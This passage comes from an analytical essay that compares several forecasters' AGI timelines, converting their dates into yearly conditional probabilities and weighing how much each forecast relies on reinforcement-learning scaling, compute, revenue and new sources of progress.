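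Part of the drop in Halstead's forecast comes from general caution. His model gave a 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which implies a conditional chance of about 30% a year before 2030 and a little under 20% a year over the next five years. He thought this was too confident and lowered both figures. Lifland also adjusted his model's forecast, which had a median in late 2030 and a 90th percentile in 2062. He moved both dates later because the model might contain mistakes and doesn't account for shortages of training data. This cut the conditional chance after the median from about 5% a year to 3%.

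This kind of caution makes the yearly chance of AGI, given that it hasn't arrived yet, fall even if nothing slows down. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods work well, giving AGI a 20% chance of arriving each year, and a 50% chance that they don't, giving it a 2% chance. The overall yearly chance starts at 11%. After five years without AGI, the pessimistic view looks more likely, and the yearly chance has dropped to 7%. A thin tail may therefore mostly reflect a forecaster's doubt about whether current methods work well.

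Lifland's percentiles also can't show whether anything changes in 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between his 10th percentile, in mid-2027, and his median, about 30% lies before 2030, and the conditional chance keeps rising until 2032. His 3% is an average over half a century, so the chance could fall at almost any point in that period. He also moved his median to mid-2030 in April 2026, so the one used here is out of date.

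Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI early, but his chance of it arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, also peaked after 2028. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by Toby Ord, divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term. The forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gave it a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The conditional chance is about 11% a year until January 2029, 15% a year in the next term and 10% a year in the one after. His single most likely year was 2028, but the chance would be higher in a year in the early 2030s if such AI had not arrived before then.

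### Ryan Greenblatt's three forecasts

Greenblatt changed his mind twice in about a year and explained why each time, so comparing his forecasts gives a rough sense of how much RL matters. The milestone in the first two rows is full automation of AI research and development.

| Forecast | By the start of 2029 | Later figure | Conditional chance before 2029 | Conditional chance afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
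| January 2025 | 25% | 50% by the start of 2033 | 7% | 10% |
| After GPT-5, August 2025 | 15% | 45% by the start of 2033 | 5% | 10% |
| April 2026 | 30% | 50% by early 2031 | 12% | 14% |

The last row uses a slightly easier milestone, the point at which a lab would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to 2020 AI. He gave full automation about a 26% chance by the end of 2028.

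#### Why he lowered it in 2025

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains the first change. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought that much more RL and larger training runs might produce very fast progress that year, something like a 50% time horizon of eight hours by GPT-5's release. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Labs had scaled up RL a lot and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4, without any very large jump.

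Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But he thought the data also fitted a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by progress close to the old average. He thought it plausible that RL on a fixed pretrained model had diminishing returns, though labs hadn't been scaling it for long enough to tell.

He thought full automation by 2029 probably required AI that could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, so task length would have to double every 96 days. He gave that about a 25% chance. Once AI reached that point, he expected it to need roughly two more years to do all the research engineering, and another three months to a year and a half to do the rest of the research. That left too little time to reach full automation by 2029 without an unusually fast start.

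The forecast for 2033 barely moved, because steady progress in 2025 had made the forecaster more confident that the trend would last. Disappointment with RL led him to take ten percentage points from the years before 2029, but he moved five of them only as far as 2029–2032 and the other five to later years.

#### Why he raised it in 2026

By April 2026 he had nearly doubled the figure again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives his reasons. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were better than he expected, as was the later Opus 4.6. AI agents were also finishing some software projects that would take people months or years. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he had expected time horizons about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long.

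He attributes much of this to agents being able to check their own results. An agent can write a set of tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat, so a bad decision seldom ruins the project. Labs can also train on such tasks more easily, but he thinks AI gains much more from checking its own work than from a lab being able to check the work in training. If he is right, some of these gains would survive even if more RL stopped helping, because they come from what the agent does on the job.

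Several of his other reasons have little to do with RL. He thought training compute would increase a lot in 2026, probably mostly for pretraining, and he expected big returns from it. He had also found that better scaffolding (the software that organises an agent's work) got more out of existing models than he had expected.

Before this, he had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, because some of the 2025 progress came from easy gains in RL and from spending more per task. He still thought those gains partly explained the fast progress of 2025, but he came to believe that other factors mattered more. So he could accept that the easiest RL gains were over and still nearly double his probability for the years before 2029.

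This isn't a clean experiment, because Greenblatt also said that the new results had raised his opinion of RL, and he didn't say how much each reason contributed to the increase. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update calculated that, on the newest trend, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in February 2029, only about six months earlier than Greenblatt's 2025 post had implied. Yet Greenblatt's median for full automation had moved two years earlier. Most of that change must therefore come from expecting faster progress than the trend, or a shorter gap between month-long tasks and full automation.

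In all three forecasts, Greenblatt's conditional chance is higher after 2029 than before. He expects compute growth to start slowing within about three years, but also expects AI to be speeding up its own development by then. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is far more confident about the near term. He gave fully automated AI research more than a 60% chance by the end of 2028, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). That is at least 30% a year, but without a figure for a later date, we can't tell whether he expects the yearly chance to drop.

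Greenblatt's medians for the 2026 research milestone and for AI that beats top experts at everything are about three and a half years apart, but he thinks the wait between the two will probably be only about 1.75 years if the research milestone comes before 2035. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, and together these chances push the later median back. Adding a typical delay to an Automated Coder forecast will therefore give a median for AGI that is too early.

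### Ord's case for a very wide forecast

Ord's forecast implies no drop in the yearly chance of transformative AI at 2030, although he has argued that extra RL compute yields little and that the cheap part of the scale-up is almost over. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, and he gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. The yearly chance, given that it has not already arrived, is about 3.5% until early 2029, about 6% from then until 2038, and less than 2% afterwards.

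His milestone is demanding, because it requires AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This explains some of the difference between his forecast and the AI Futures Project's.

The rest comes mostly from how Ord treats disagreement. In Forethought's essay, he argues that a narrow forecast gives almost no chance that well-informed people with other views are right, even though each side should expect to be wrong fairly often. He adds that many of those people have wide forecasts. Kokotajlo's 80% interval, for example, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood that forecast would sum it up as "no idea", and that this would be more accurate than "four years".

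Ord kept his 2038 median in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). He said RL brought the recent leaps in mathematics and coding, but most work can't be checked automatically. For example, an AI learning to run a café through RL would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He also noted that each time AI masters a benchmark, people find another ability it lacks, and nobody knows whether one more such ability remains or ten.

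Ord thinks AGI may need new concepts if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s. He considers 2030 too early to conclude that current methods have failed, which would explain why his conditional chance falls so late.

Ord's case for wide uncertainty is stronger than his case for 2038. Several of the forecasts he compares date from 2022 and 2023, and according to 80,000 Hours, every group of forecasters has shortened its estimates dramatically in recent years. Giving old forecasts the same weight as new ones makes the combined forecast too late. Ord's median also stayed the same between March and July, while others who follow AI closely moved theirs earlier during 2026.

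### Erdil's case for several decades

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away and gave it a 30% chance within ten. His chance for each year, given that it has not happened yet, hardly changes, from 3.5% in the first decade to 3.3% in the second. Like many of the other forecasters, he expected progress to slow, but he thought the slowdown would begin so far short of full automation that the years before 2030 would be no more likely to bring it than later years.

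Erdil started from revenue because it measures what AI can do in the economy. People who could work remotely earn roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its long-run rate. But growth that fast usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and after the dot-com boom it grew about ten times more slowly. He therefore assumed that the growth rate would fall by around 30% with each doubling.

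He didn't expect automated research to prevent this. Researchers do much more than write code, and AI software depends on experiments and real-world data as well as ideas. He gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for a few months while the stock of compute at most doubled. He thought AI could make the whole economy grow much faster, but only after automating a large part of it.

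He also expected AI to need about as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced. At his estimate of 10^15 operations a second per brain, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years.

Revenue has grown much faster than Erdil's argument would imply. The leading AI companies now earn about $100 billion a year. If their revenue tripled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in mid-2031. With Erdil's 30% slowdown per doubling, it wouldn't reach that level until the early 2040s, even starting from the 5.5-fold annual rate of the first nine months of 2026. His conclusion can therefore still hold, but only if growth starts to slow, and so far it has sped up each year.

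His 2025 observation about revenue per chip has held up less well. He noted that it hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out, and thought it might even fall by 2030. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 had risen 50% since agents took off in December 2025, although newer chips were much better and the world's supply of compute was tripling every year. Customers evidently found more valuable uses for the same hardware.

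### New sources of progress

Todd himself objects to a forecast of fading gains because new sources of progress usually replace old ones. When gains from pretraining seemed to be running out in 2024, reasoning models arrived. He doesn't think this was luck, because researchers can tell when a method is reaching diminishing returns and start looking for another. By his count, a new driver of progress has appeared every one or two years, so he expects at least one more by 2030. Two likely targets are models that learn from fewer examples and models that keep learning after release.

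If such advances come at random at that rate, the chance of none between December 2026 and the end of 2029 is 5% to 20%. But that rate depends on what counts as a new driver. Todd lists reasoning, longer thinking and agents separately, yet RL made models reliable enough to think for longer, and labs also use it to train agents. If RL stopped helping, all three could slow at once. A new driver might also add much less than RL did.

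Earlier drivers of AI progress can also become important again. Pretraining seemed to produce weak gains in 2025, but a larger pretraining run is the leading explanation for the later jump with Mythos. Todd thinks labs had slowed the growth of pretraining because other methods produced larger gains, so they could move compute back to pretraining if RL began to produce smaller ones.

He expects new drivers of progress to appear as long as the computing power and research talent going into AI keep rising. His argument is a good reply to the view that progress will slow in 2027 or 2028 as gains from RL run out, but it is much weaker for the 2030s, when both inputs will probably be growing more slowly. A forecaster who accepts it should put more probability before 2030 and still expect a drop afterwards.

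### What each forecast relies on

Of these forecasters, Wiblin comes closest to saying that AI can arrive early only if labs keep scaling up RL, though none of them says it. One of his four main uncertainties is how much RL on checkable tasks improves other skills. If it improves them a lot, he thinks more RL alone might bring AI to human level at messy work. If it improves them only a little, AI could become a superhuman coder and still be mediocre at running a small business.

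The evidence Wiblin collected on messy work is mixed. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, models finished with around $10,000, up from about $1,000 a year earlier. Its designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. An AI managing a real café in Stockholm hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Models are clearly improving at messy work, but Wiblin found no test that could show whether they are improving as quickly as they are at coding. His own timelines shortened by about a year in 2026, and he still sees a real chance that AGI takes until the mid-2030s.

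Todd bases his forecast mainly on compute, researchers and revenue. He accepts that RL can now grow only as fast as total training compute, but still puts 40% on the fast scenario. Nesov bases his probabilities on compute, although he expected larger pretrained models to make better use of RL. Erdil relies on revenue, compute and data. Greenblatt gives RL a direct role, alongside pretraining, scaffolding and AI's help with research.

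The AI Futures Project's forecasters rely on compute and on AI automating research. Halstead's adjustments to his model include a possible jump from pretraining and higher investment, but not RL. RL gains probably still affect the AI Futures Project's dates through the trends it extrapolates. The group's April 2026 update moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both shortened the doubling time they assumed for time horizons, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If RL caused much of the faster doubling, some of the probability they give to early dates depends on RL, although neither lists it as a reason.
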